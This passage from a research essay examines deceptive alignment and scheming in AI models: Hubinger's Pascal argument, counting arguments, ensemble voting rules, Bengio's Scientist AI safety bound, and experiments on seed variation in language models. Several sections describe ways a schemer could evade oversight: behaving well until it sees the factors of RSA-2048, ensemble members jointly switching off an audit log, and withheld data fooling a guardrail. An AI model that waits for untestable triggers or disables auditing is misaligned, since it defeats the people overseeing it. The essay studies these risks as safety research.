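The size of the gap also determines whether the small differences that Mingard and colleagues found matter. If gradient descent produces some function ten times as often as random sampling would, that is a shift of 3.3 bits, which hardly matters against a gap of 10,000 bits but could change which function is more likely when the gap is only a few bits. Experimenters can also tell two functions apart only on the inputs they test, so a model with a goal and a model without it count as the same function in an experiment like this if the goal affects behaviour only on other inputs.

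### Why deception might win either way

Hubinger's best guess was that training favours deceptive models whether path dependence is high or low. He assumed training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. Three kinds of model would do well, and he compared them to three people who follow the Bible, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal follows it because he is afraid of going to Hell, though he would rather be doing mathematics.

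If path dependence is high, the model begins with rough proxies for the intended goal, such as running right in the coin game. To become a Christ, it has to end up with perfect proxies before it learns that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely, because improving the proxies and learning about the world both have diminishing returns, so gradient descent should make progress on both together. To become a Luther, the model needs an internal pointer to what the designers want, which is easy to get slightly wrong, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may follow a human instead of its mother. Training has to correct each such error separately.

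To become a Pascal, a model only needs its proxies to turn into long-term goals. If it cares about collecting coins in the long term and knows how training works, it has a reason to do whatever gets rewarded so that it can collect coins later. It then immediately uses everything it knows about what the designers want. From that point on, it would score the same if it cared about stamps or paperclips instead, so training no longer changes its goal, except perhaps through side effects such as weight decay. The model keeps whatever proxies it had at that point, and with high path dependence these would differ from run to run. An ensemble might then consist entirely of Pascals with different goals.

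For low path dependence, Hubinger compares how simple and how fast the three kinds of model are. He imagines a model as a picture of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. The first two are much the same in every kind, so only the objectives differ in length. A Christ's objective has to spell out everything the designers want, and a Luther's has to point to it correctly. A Pascal can have any long-term objective, however short, and it needn't get longer when the designers want something more complicated. Pascals are slower, because each time they have to work out that good behaviour serves their own ends, but Hubinger doesn't expect this to prevent them. He expects developers to move away from a preference for speed because, in results he showed from a translation task, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. If training always selects the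 simplest long-term objective, then every member is a Pascal with the same objective.

Robert Kirk objected to this in the comments, arguing that a Pascal must already represent what training rewards, and have some internal way of referring to it, in order to plan for it. A model with the intended goal could use the same reference as its objective instead of spelling out everything the designers want a second time, so its objective might be as short as a Pascal's. Kirk also doubted that extending a goal into the long term is always a small change, because the model must first be able to plan that far ahead, and some proxies, such as "start wrapping up near the end of the task", have no obvious long-term version.

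In the talk, Hubinger said that a Pascal doesn't have to store what the designers want, because it can work this out each time. But a good model should be able to work out anything a Pascal can, so Kirk seems right that the talk overstates how much simpler a Pascal is. He thought this meant that good models are at less of a disadvantage than Hubinger believed. It could also mean that the difference in simplicity is a few bits rather than thousands, which would put $p$ somewhere in the middle and make an ensemble much more useful.

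When asked for numbers, Hubinger gave about a 90% chance that deceptive alignment would eventually appear if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments. He gave about a 30% chance of deceptive language models if language modelling turned out to be the first route to transformative AI. He asked people not to take these figures too seriously. Someone who says 30% and believes in low path dependence thinks there is a 30% chance that all five members are deceptive and a 70% chance that none are, so the figures don't measure how often deception would recur across training runs.

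### Counting the goals

The talk also makes a quicker argument, that there is only one Christ, a few Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains this counting argument in more detail. Only fairly specific goals would lead an honest model to do well in training, but a schemer (roughly Hubinger's Pascal) could do equally well with almost any long-term goal. So there are more possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect to get one. Carlsmith prefers a hazier version, in which the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with one.

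Taken at face value, the counting argument predicts that every model in an ensemble will scheme but that they will have different goals. With a million equally likely goals, two schemers have a one in a million chance of sharing one. The simplicity argument predicts more sharing because it gives more weight to simpler goals. If the simplest goal had half the probability, the next simplest a quarter, and so on, two schemers would have the same goal a third of the time.

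Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the counting argument would also prove that neural networks never learn anything. Take a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 400 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give nonsense for the other pairs. The share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. By the counting argument, the network should have memorized its examples without learning to add, but it does generalize.

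A network can also fit its training data and do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks like this. Their weights were usually quite close to those of networks that did well on new data, but ordinary gradient descent still produced a network that did well.

They argue that the counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when you have no reason to think one is more likely. They reject the principle and put the chance that scheming appears spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

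Hubinger replied in the comments that they had counted the wrong things. You should count programs, or settings of the weights, and a simple function has far more of these than a complicated one. There is only one straight line through a row of points, but there are a great many programs that draw it, because you can take the shortest one and add any amount of useless text at the end. If you write long programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a fraction $2^{-L}$ of them will begin with a given program of $L$ bits. Suppose that a program for memorizing needs $L'$ bits of machinery plus $m$ bits to store arbitrary answers. There are $2^m$ versions of it, and their total share is

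$$2^m\cdot2^{-(L'+m)}=2^{-L'}.$$

The number of ways to memorize cancels out, so memorizing is favored only if its machinery is shorter than the program for the line.

The same thing happens with goals. Suppose a schemer needs $A$ bits apart from its goal. All the schemers together then have a share of about $2^{-A}$, however many goals they could have. If a model with the intended goal needs $B$ bits of machinery and $h$ bits to specify that goal, we are underwater by

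$$k=(B+h)-A$$

bits. Hubinger thinks that $A$ and $B$ are about equal and that $h$ is large. Kirk's objection amounts to saying that $h$ is small, because the model can refer to something it already represents. If scheming also needs extra machinery, $A$ is larger than $B$ and $k$ could be negative. Bengio and colleagues make a related argument about pure predictors, for which any goal at all is extra length.

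So Hubinger's reply does defend counting against the overfitting example, because counting programs correctly predicts that networks generalize. But it doesn't establish how large $A$, $B$ and $h$ are in a real neural network, and the large number of possible goals is no longer evidence by itself. Hubinger said he would be happy to count the weight settings of real networks but didn't think anyone understood them well enough. Mingard and colleagues' result is some reason to think that weight settings would be the right thing to count.

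*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which shows that "random" has no definite meaning until you describe the procedure. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you join two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

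A commenter objected that friendly goals will be rare under nearly any procedure unless it builds in a lot of specific information. The post's author replied that, of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, yet it isn't hard to have a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author allows that counting possible outcomes gives some evidence, but less the further the counting is from how developers actually train these systems. That seems fair. Training data are specific information, and the people in this argument disagree about how much they do to make friendly goals likely.

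Belrose and Pope also think that an AI has no goal apart from the patterns of behaviour it learns from its training data. They add that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, which makes a model that behaves well until it detects some subtle cue less likely. If they are right, most runs produce no schemer. They don't discuss what this implies for ensembles, but members of an ensemble trained on the same data would also learn the same patterns, so any bad pattern in the data would probably turn up in all of them.

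### Four kinds of ensemble

The members of an ensemble might all share one hidden goal. They might have different goals and act either alike or differently. Or most of them might have no hidden goal.

Suppose five members run a company's payment system. At some step, a member with a hidden goal assigns a probability of 0.9 to a harmful action that serves that goal and 0.1 to the intended action. A member without a hidden goal always chooses the intended action. An averaging rule draws an action from the average of the five sets of probabilities. Under the consensus rule, which Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses, the system asks a person for help when members disagree.

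| Ensemble | Averaging: chance of harm | Consensus: chance of harm | Consensus: chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All share one goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Different goals, same harmful action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Different goals, all behaving well for now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different goals, different harmful actions | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| One has a goal, four have none | 0.18 | 0 | 0.9 |

Averaging doesn't reduce the risk of harm when members pursue different goals in different ways. Each of the five harmful actions gets a probability of only 0.18, but the chance that the system takes one of them is still 0.9. Averaging works better when the output is a number. If each member independently pushes a price estimate up or down by the same amount, the average typically moves by a bit less than half that amount.

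The consensus rule stops all five models from achieving their goals, even though none of them is on the company's side. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires one model to be right about the person it imitates, but preventing harm only requires that at least one member give each harmful action a very low probability. That member can be a schemer, as long as it has no use for that action. However, the system asks for help nine times out of ten. It asks just as often when only one member has a goal, so the person would have to look at the members' separate answers to find out how many are bad.

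Members with different goals can still want the same action, such as avoiding shutdown, and this weakens a consensus rule as protection against schemers. For example, all five members may approve a harmful action like switching off the log that auditors use to check the payments, and the rule would then allow it.

The variety of goals may help little. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each run independently has a 90% chance of producing a schemer, with one of a thousand equally likely goals. The chance that all five members scheme for the same goal is about six in ten trillion. But the chance that all five scheme, whatever their goals, is 59%, and then no member is left to object to switching off the log.

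Before such an opportunity arises, five patient schemers look the same as five good models, as the row of zeros shows. Hubinger expects that staging a fake opportunity would expose early deceptive models. But when somebody suggested testing models on new kinds of input, he answered that a model can wait for an input the testers can't produce. His example, taken from Paul Christiano, is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A model could behave well until it sees the factors, which it can check with one multiplication, and the testers couldn't test for this because they can't find the factors themselves.

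It would then matter a great deal whether the members wait for the same signal. If each has its own, one will act first, while the other four are still behaving well and will block it as good models would. If they all wait for the same public event, they will stop behaving well at the same moment, and the rule will protect the company only if they then try to do different things.

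## What does the safety argument for a Bayesian predictor imply for repeated training?

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the AI safety laboratory LawZero, wants to change how AI models are trained so that they don't develop hidden goals. He proposes a system called Scientist AI, which only estimates how probable statements are. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

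### A predictor with no reward for consequences

You give the predictor a statement $y$ and some context $x$, and it returns a probability $Q(y\mid x)$. Training pushes this towards one particular number, the Bayesian posterior $P_n(y\mid x)$ given a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the posterior as an average over theories of how the world works. Each theory $T$ gets the weight

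$$P_n(T)\propto 2^{-L(T)}\,P(D_n\mid T),$$

where $L(T)$ is the theory's length in bits and $P(D_n\mid T)$ is the probability it gives to the data. Short theories that fit well count the most. There are far too many theories to add up, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the average.

Two features of the training should prevent the network from acquiring goals. The first is that most text enters the dataset as a record that somebody made a claim. For example, the dataset might record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The network has to estimate whether the claim is true. An ordinary language model instead learns to write what the society would write, and may pick up human drives in doing so.

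The other is that the results of using a prediction never affect training. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on consequences, including choosing between saved versions of the network by how well they did after deployment. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, because its score depends only on how closely it matches the posterior. A separate program, the guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

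The 2026 paper sets out requirements for such a system but doesn't describe one that anyone has built, so the case for its safety is entirely theoretical.

### What a hidden agenda would cost

Some of the theories in the average might contain a goal. A theory like this could fit all the data and then make a false prediction when that would serve its goal. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely for two reasons.

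The first is that an agenda makes a theory longer. If the agenda takes 10 extra bits to write, the theory's prior weight falls by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and an elaborate agenda would probably take many more bits. The second is that planning uses up computation. The network that works out each theory's predictions never has enough computation, so spending some on a long-term plan makes other predictions worse, and the theory then fits the data less well. They add that this threat needs more research.

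The length argument is stronger here than in the dispute about Christs and Pascals, because the good model there needed a goal too, whereas an honest theory of the world needs none, so the whole agenda is extra. But the factor of 1,024 applies to one particular agenda. Bits that only pick one agenda out of many cancel out when you add up all the agendas, just as the number of goals did before. Only the bits that any agenda needs, such as those for planning machinery, reduce the total, and nobody knows how many there are. Data could also cancel the penalty, if a theory with an agenda made the observed data 1,024 times more probable than its honest rival did.

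Every training run approximates the same average, so the bad theory has a weight of 1 in 1,025 in all of them, which doesn't mean that one run in 1,025 goes wrong. Suppose the honest theory gives a harm a probability of 50% and the bad one gives it 0%. Every member of an ensemble should then answer about 49.95%. Retraining doesn't remove the bad theory's influence, though that influence is very small.

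All this concerns theories inside the posterior. The network that approximates the posterior could have its own hidden goal, which the prior over theories does not penalize. The 2026 paper addresses that case.

### The bound, step by step

The designers first choose a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ on how much the system may add to its probability. They measure the increase in log-odds, where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

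$$a_H(Q)=\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{logit}\,P_n(H\mid Q\text{ deployed})-\mathrm{logit}\,P_n(H\mid\text{no answers given})\bigr).$$

"Deployed" here means deployed behind the guardrail. A predictor is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ is greater than $A_{\text{safe}}$. If $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.1, for example, a harm that would happen anyway with probability 1 in 1,000 could rise to about 1.1 in 1,000 before the predictor counted as dangerous. Because the guardrail uses the predictor's estimates of harm, a predictor normally has to underestimate harm repeatedly to be dangerous.

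Bengio and colleagues next sort predictors into narrow bands by their loss $J(Q)$, which measures how far they are from the posterior. The loss is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. Predictors within a band are about equally far from the posterior overall, though they make different errors.

Let $\nu_t$ be the probability distribution over predictors after $t$ steps of training. Before training it is $\nu_0$, the distribution that the random starting weights produce. The bound uses two numbers. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training:

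$$R_{\text{shell}}=\max_B\ \nu_0(\text{dangerous}\mid B).$$

$C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band. At every step and in every band,

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\;\nu_0(\text{dangerous}\mid B).$$

The probability that a run has produced a dangerous predictor by step $t$ is the sum over bands of the chance of being in the band times the chance of being dangerous once there. So

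$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous})=\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B\nu_t(B)=C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The last step works because the chances of being in the various bands add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two loss bands. Nearly all untrained networks are in the high-loss band, where one in ten million is dangerous. A few are in the low-loss band, where one in a million is dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the maximum over bands, so it is one in a million. Training moves practically every run into the low-loss band, which by itself raises the risk tenfold, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ already accounts for that increase. If training can also make dangerous predictors up to 50 times as common within a band, the bound is one in 20,000.

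### What the proof leaves open

If $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, the theorem follows by algebra, but the bound is useful only if the product is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors should be small, but they don't prove it for any particular harm, and they say neither can be computed directly in practice.

The paper does prove that the posterior gives two futures the same probability if swapping them would leave the prior and the past unchanged. This symmetry doesn't make the posterior safe. The paper has to assume that the posterior, used behind the guardrail, stays within $A_{\text{safe}}$, and that nobody has rigged the prior or the data. If the posterior were dangerous, predictors very close to it would presumably be dangerous too, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be close to 1 in the lowest band, and the bound would be useless. The definition of danger also uses the posterior's probability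 of harm, so a predictor can count as safe and still lead to a disaster to which the posterior gives a low probability.

For a low-loss band, $\nu_0(\text{dangerous}\mid B)$ is essentially the fraction of dangerous predictors under the random sampling that Mingard and colleagues compared with gradient descent, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much more likely gradient descent is than that sampling to produce a dangerous predictor. Their finding that gradient descent and random sampling mostly agree is mild evidence that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, at least for the inputs they tested, but it is not evidence that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. If Hubinger is right that most well-fitting models are deceptive, and if that carries over to predictors, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is close to 1 even before accounting for any effect of gradient descent.

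Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 of the chatbot's messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction making all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. They call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

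An appendix makes the argument geometric. Think of a predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each query. In the simplest version, the arrows in a band all have the same length and point in random directions, and a predictor is dangerous only if its arrow lies largely along the few coordinates that matter for the harm. With 10,000 coordinates, of which 100 matter, a random arrow has on average 1% of its squared length along those 100. The formula in the appendix puts the chance of its having at least half there below $10^{-3{,}500}$. The general version is

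$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\le\exp\bigl[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\log N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\bigr].$$

The last term, $d_B\Psi_B$, is the rarity that comes from geometry, and the other three terms reduce it. $N_H(B)$ is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. $K_B^{\mu}$ allows for starting weights that favour dangerous patterns more than random arrows would, and $K_B(t)$ allows for training that does the same.

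But a network with random weights differs from a random arrow because its outputs all come from the same weights, and random weights tend to produce simple functions. One goal inside a network could cause all 10,000 errors. If a goal like this took 100 more bits to specify than an honest predictor with the same loss, you might expect it in about one network in $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, however many errors it caused. That is still extremely rare, but the rarity now depends on the length of the goal rather than the number of errors, and people disagree about that length. In the formula, $K_B^{\mu}$ would be enormous and would cancel nearly all of the geometric term.

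Bengio and colleagues consider an inner optimizer, a network that develops its own internal search for ways to reach a goal. They reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. At exactly zero loss, the predictor equals the posterior, so an inner optimizer can cause no errors. Before that, errors from any source can sustain the harm only if they form a rare pattern, and training has no signal that favours such patterns. This is a good answer to someone who thinks training would select a goal for its consequences, but it is weaker against the view that goals are a common by-product of learning to predict well, because a common cause makes the pattern less rare. They concede in the appendix that the geometric term can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which many predictors have almost the same loss. That could easily happen, because the loss is an average over queries,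 and 10,000 errors among a trillion equally weighted queries would hardly change it. They require training to give safety questions a minimum share of the weight, which helps, but there would be a great many safety questions too.

As for $C_{\text{bad}}$, training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, for instance if they had larger gradients and so learned faster. Bengio and colleagues suggest taking predictors with the same loss and checking whether quantities such as gradients can distinguish the dangerous ones. They also suggest repeating the training many times and searching the results for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but 300 runs without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million runs and a test that never missed a dangerous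 predictor.

### Running the recipe $K$ times

Bengio and colleagues don't apply their bound to ensembles, so what follows is an inference from their theorem and not one of their results.

$C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ describe the training recipe, and a new seed is a new draw from the same distribution $\nu_t$. If "dangerous" is the hidden goal in question, the recurrence rate $p$ is just $\nu_t(\text{dangerous})$. With independent seeds,

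$$P(\text{all }K\text{ runs are dangerous})=p^K\le(C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}})^K.$$

If the product is one in a thousand, the chance that all five members are dangerous is at most one in a thousand trillion. But this assumes you are certain of the bound. If you think there is a 1% chance that training concentrates on dangerous predictors so strongly that every run produces one, the risk that all five are dangerous is still about 1%.

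This is because $C_{\text{bad}}$ has the same value for every run. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Nearly every run could then be dangerous, even though almost no untrained network is. A large $C_{\text{bad}}$ would come from the objective, the optimizer or the data, and a new seed changes none of these.

The engineers could also introduce the problem when they choose which predictors to include in the ensemble. Suppose a company trains ten predictors, deploys them all, and keeps the five whose answers led to the results it liked best. Each training run may have satisfied the paper's conditions, but the company has now selected predictors for their consequences, which the conditions forbid. If dangerous predictors tend to get better results, they will be more common among the five than among the ten.

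Scientist AI would be trained from random weights rather than from a pretrained language model. If engineers started from a language model to save compute, $\nu_0$ would describe variations on that one model, and any goal the model already had could make $R_{\text{shell}}$ large for every member.

The formula also covers only the case in which every member is dangerous, but one dangerous member can be enough to cause harm. Suppose the guardrail averages five estimates and blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 1%. If four members estimate 1.2% and a dangerous one estimates 0%, the average is 0.96% and the guardrail allows the action. The relevant probability is then the chance that at least one member is dangerous, which can be as high as $K\,C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ and grows with the size of the ensemble. Giving every member a veto would stop this action.

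The paper's guarantee covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several interact. It could fail if the predictors' effects on the log-odds of a harm add up. Five predictors in different organisations that each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.1 would then raise the odds by about 65% in total, even though each is within its limit.

### What disagreement means when there is one right answer

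Repeated training normally shows something about what the data leave undecided, such as whether to label the red square by its colour or its shape. Scientist AI is supposed to work differently. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training can leave a network fully confident in one of several equally good explanations, whereas the posterior averages over them. If the colour rule and the shape rule have equal weight, the right answer for the red square is 50%, and every well-trained member should give it. The uncertainty then appears in the shared answer rather than in disagreement between members, so a consensus rule would not trigger a request for help, even though no member favours either label.

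So what would disagreement mean? Write member $i$'s answer as the posterior plus an error, $Q_i=P_n+e_i$. Then

$$Q_i-Q_j=e_i-e_j.$$

The difference between two members depends only on how far each one's training fell short, because the posterior that both were trained to match cancels out. Bengio and colleagues call this shortfall "computational uncertainty" because more computation can reduce it without new data. A fault in the posterior also cancels out, whether it comes from the prior or from the dataset.

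Suppose a manufacturer never published its records of valve failures. Given the remaining data, the posterior probability that a valve fails this year is 2%, while the real rate is 20%. Five well-trained members might estimate 1.9%, 1.9%, 2%, 2.1% and 2.1%, which agree closely but are all about ten times too low. The members would agree just as closely if somebody had removed the records on purpose to get the guardrail to approve the valves. Bengio and colleagues treat deliberate selection of the data as outside the scope of their analysis.

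Agreement doesn't even show that training has succeeded, since members can share computational errors too. The 2025 paper compares training to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. You learn a place's height only by going there, so you can miss a whole mountain range. Training can likewise miss a whole group of good theories if the search never reaches them. Members that search the same way may all miss the same group and so agree on an answer that isn't the posterior.

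Members could disagree without any fault in their training in one case, when a question sets an impossible condition. A conditional probability is a ratio, and here the ratio is zero divided by zero, so any answer fits the training objective. An example is the probability that a bridge collapses, given that it opened in 2030 and was never built. Bengio and colleagues consider such questions dangerous because a hidden process in the network could pick whichever answer served its goal without lowering the network's score. Widely different answers from well-trained members might therefore be a useful sign that a question contradicts itself.

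The effect of adding members also changes during training. Early on, the members are far from the posterior and make different errors, so one member's answer may expose another's error. If training converges, they all give the posterior's answers, and the recurrence rate for danger goes to 0 if the posterior is well within the safety limit, or to 1 if it is well outside it. To find out whether the prior or the dataset is at fault, you would have to train some members with a different prior or different data, so that they approach a different posterior.

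## How much do models differ when only the random seed changes?

You can estimate a recurrence rate by running one training recipe many times and counting how often a behaviour appears. This is expensive with large models, so researchers have mostly used small ones. They have also mostly looked for abilities and grammatical rules, which are easier to test for than goals.

### A hundred fine-tunes of BERT

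The BERT models that Hubinger cited as evidence of divergence come from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer changed. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

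McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. When the subject and object were swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

A model that guessed would get about half of these questions right, so a model that scores 0% is consistently following a rule. Other runs followed that rule much less, even though they scored almost the same on the standard test.

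In the underspecification paper discussed earlier, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on artificially degraded ones, such as pixelated photographs. This is weaker evidence about goals, because failing to recognise a pixelated dog is a loss of ability rather than a difference in goals.

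### Retraining whole language models

The BERT runs shared their pretraining, but in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pretraining with different seeds. They trained new copies of Pythia, a family of small open language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten runs of each size. The seed determined the starting weights and how the software packed the training documents into batches.

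Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed. The researchers called a run an outlier if its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for models of that size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were runs of the 410-million-parameter model, and in both the training loss had suddenly jumped.

Individual answers were much less stable. To compare two runs on multiple-choice questions, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

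$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the fraction of questions on which the two runs give the same answer and $p_e$ is the fraction you would expect by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

For comparison, suppose two unrelated models each answer half the questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. They would both be right on 25% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 8%, so they would agree on 33%, about half of 62.5%. So retrained models probably do succeed and fail on many of the same questions, as Hubinger expected, but they still disagree on more than a third overall.

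Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, was highest about 1,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run, when the models had learned very little. Kappa was then about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answer by default. This small example of shared error shows that high agreement doesn't necessarily mean the models are reliable.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the same family of models in finer detail, using five runs of each size. For a given context $s$, they compared the probabilities that two runs, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, assign to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their measure of similarity is

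$$\text{conv}(s)=-E_{\theta,\theta'}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid s))\bigr],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

By about step 256, the runs had all learned how common each token is, which made them very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the context, each in its own way, and became less alike even though all of them were getting better at prediction. After that, they slowly became more similar again. A set of retrained BERT models also became more similar late in training.

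The runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", and less well on nouns and verbs. On rare tokens they were less alike at the end of training than at the beginning, when their weights were random. The situations that would reveal a hidden goal are probably also rare in training, so two models could agree on nearly all ordinary text and still have learned different things about those situations.

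### The same job in a different place

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared what happens inside retrained models. They trained a tiny language model with 3 million parameters four times. The model has 16 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they disturbed the weights slightly and measured how the model's predictions of individual tokens changed along with its overall performance. They then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar patterns across the 16 heads close together.

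The maps for the four seeds look very similar. In each, the tokens that complete a repeated phrase separate from the rest. But different heads deal with repetition in different runs. In the run they studied most closely, the researchers also found a previously unnoticed structure that seems to count consecutive spaces in the text. Counting spaces isn't a goal, but the model learned to do it without anybody asking, and the overall similarity of the maps suggests that the training setup is responsible for much of what a model learns in this way.

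Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, also found both similarities and differences among nine runs of the smallest Pythia model. They studied how the model distinguishes the senses of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In every run, performance improved sharply at about the same point in training, and an attention head began to attend strongly to the adjective. That head was in the third layer in about half the runs and the fourth in the others.

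The seed can also affect when a model learns a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested all 50 Pythia runs on a simple repetition task. The prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned it, but at different points in training.

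The ability usually appeared between one saved version of the model and the next. To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version just after the jump and imposed them on the version just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. So each run had to learn which parts of the input to attend to, and when that happened depended on chance.

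These differences wouldn't help a vote, because members that do the same thing with different heads still give the same answer. The differences do make inspection harder. An investigator might trace a hidden goal to a head in the third layer of one member, then find nothing in the third layer of the next because the goal is in the fourth. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that researchers who study one trained model can't tell whether they have found something fundamental or an accident of that run.

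### Runs that fall into two groups

The experiments described so far mostly found small differences around a typical result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found cases with no typical result, because some runs learned one thing and the rest learned another.

A clear example is a grammar task in which a small language model turns statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every question in the training data. The correct rule, called hierarchical, moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on sentences such as "The dog that can swim has barked", where the hierarchical rule produces "Has the dog that can swim barked?" and the linear rule produces "Can the dog that swim has barked?" A model that always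 uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% on sentences like this, and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%.

The training data also contained ordinary statements, some favouring the hierarchical rule and others the linear one. The researchers varied the mixture and trained models with 80 different seeds for each setting. When 90% of these statements favoured the hierarchical rule, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. At 10%, the scores again split into two groups, one at 0% and the other at roughly 80–100%. Even when every statement favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs learned the linear one.

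This case is like the red circles and blue squares, except that the seed determines which rule the model learns. An ensemble is most useful in this situation. Suppose that one run in five learns the linear rule. In an ensemble of five, linear models would be the majority only 5.8% of the time, and all five would be linear about 0.03% of the time. About two-thirds of such ensembles would contain both kinds of model, so their members would disagree on the sentence about the dog, and someone could find out why.

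Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in abilities. At each model size, they trained 200 models with different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer numbers well and others failed almost completely. They also took a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomized its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained each version further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. This split didn't appear in the training losses, whose distribution across the 80 runs had a single smooth hump.

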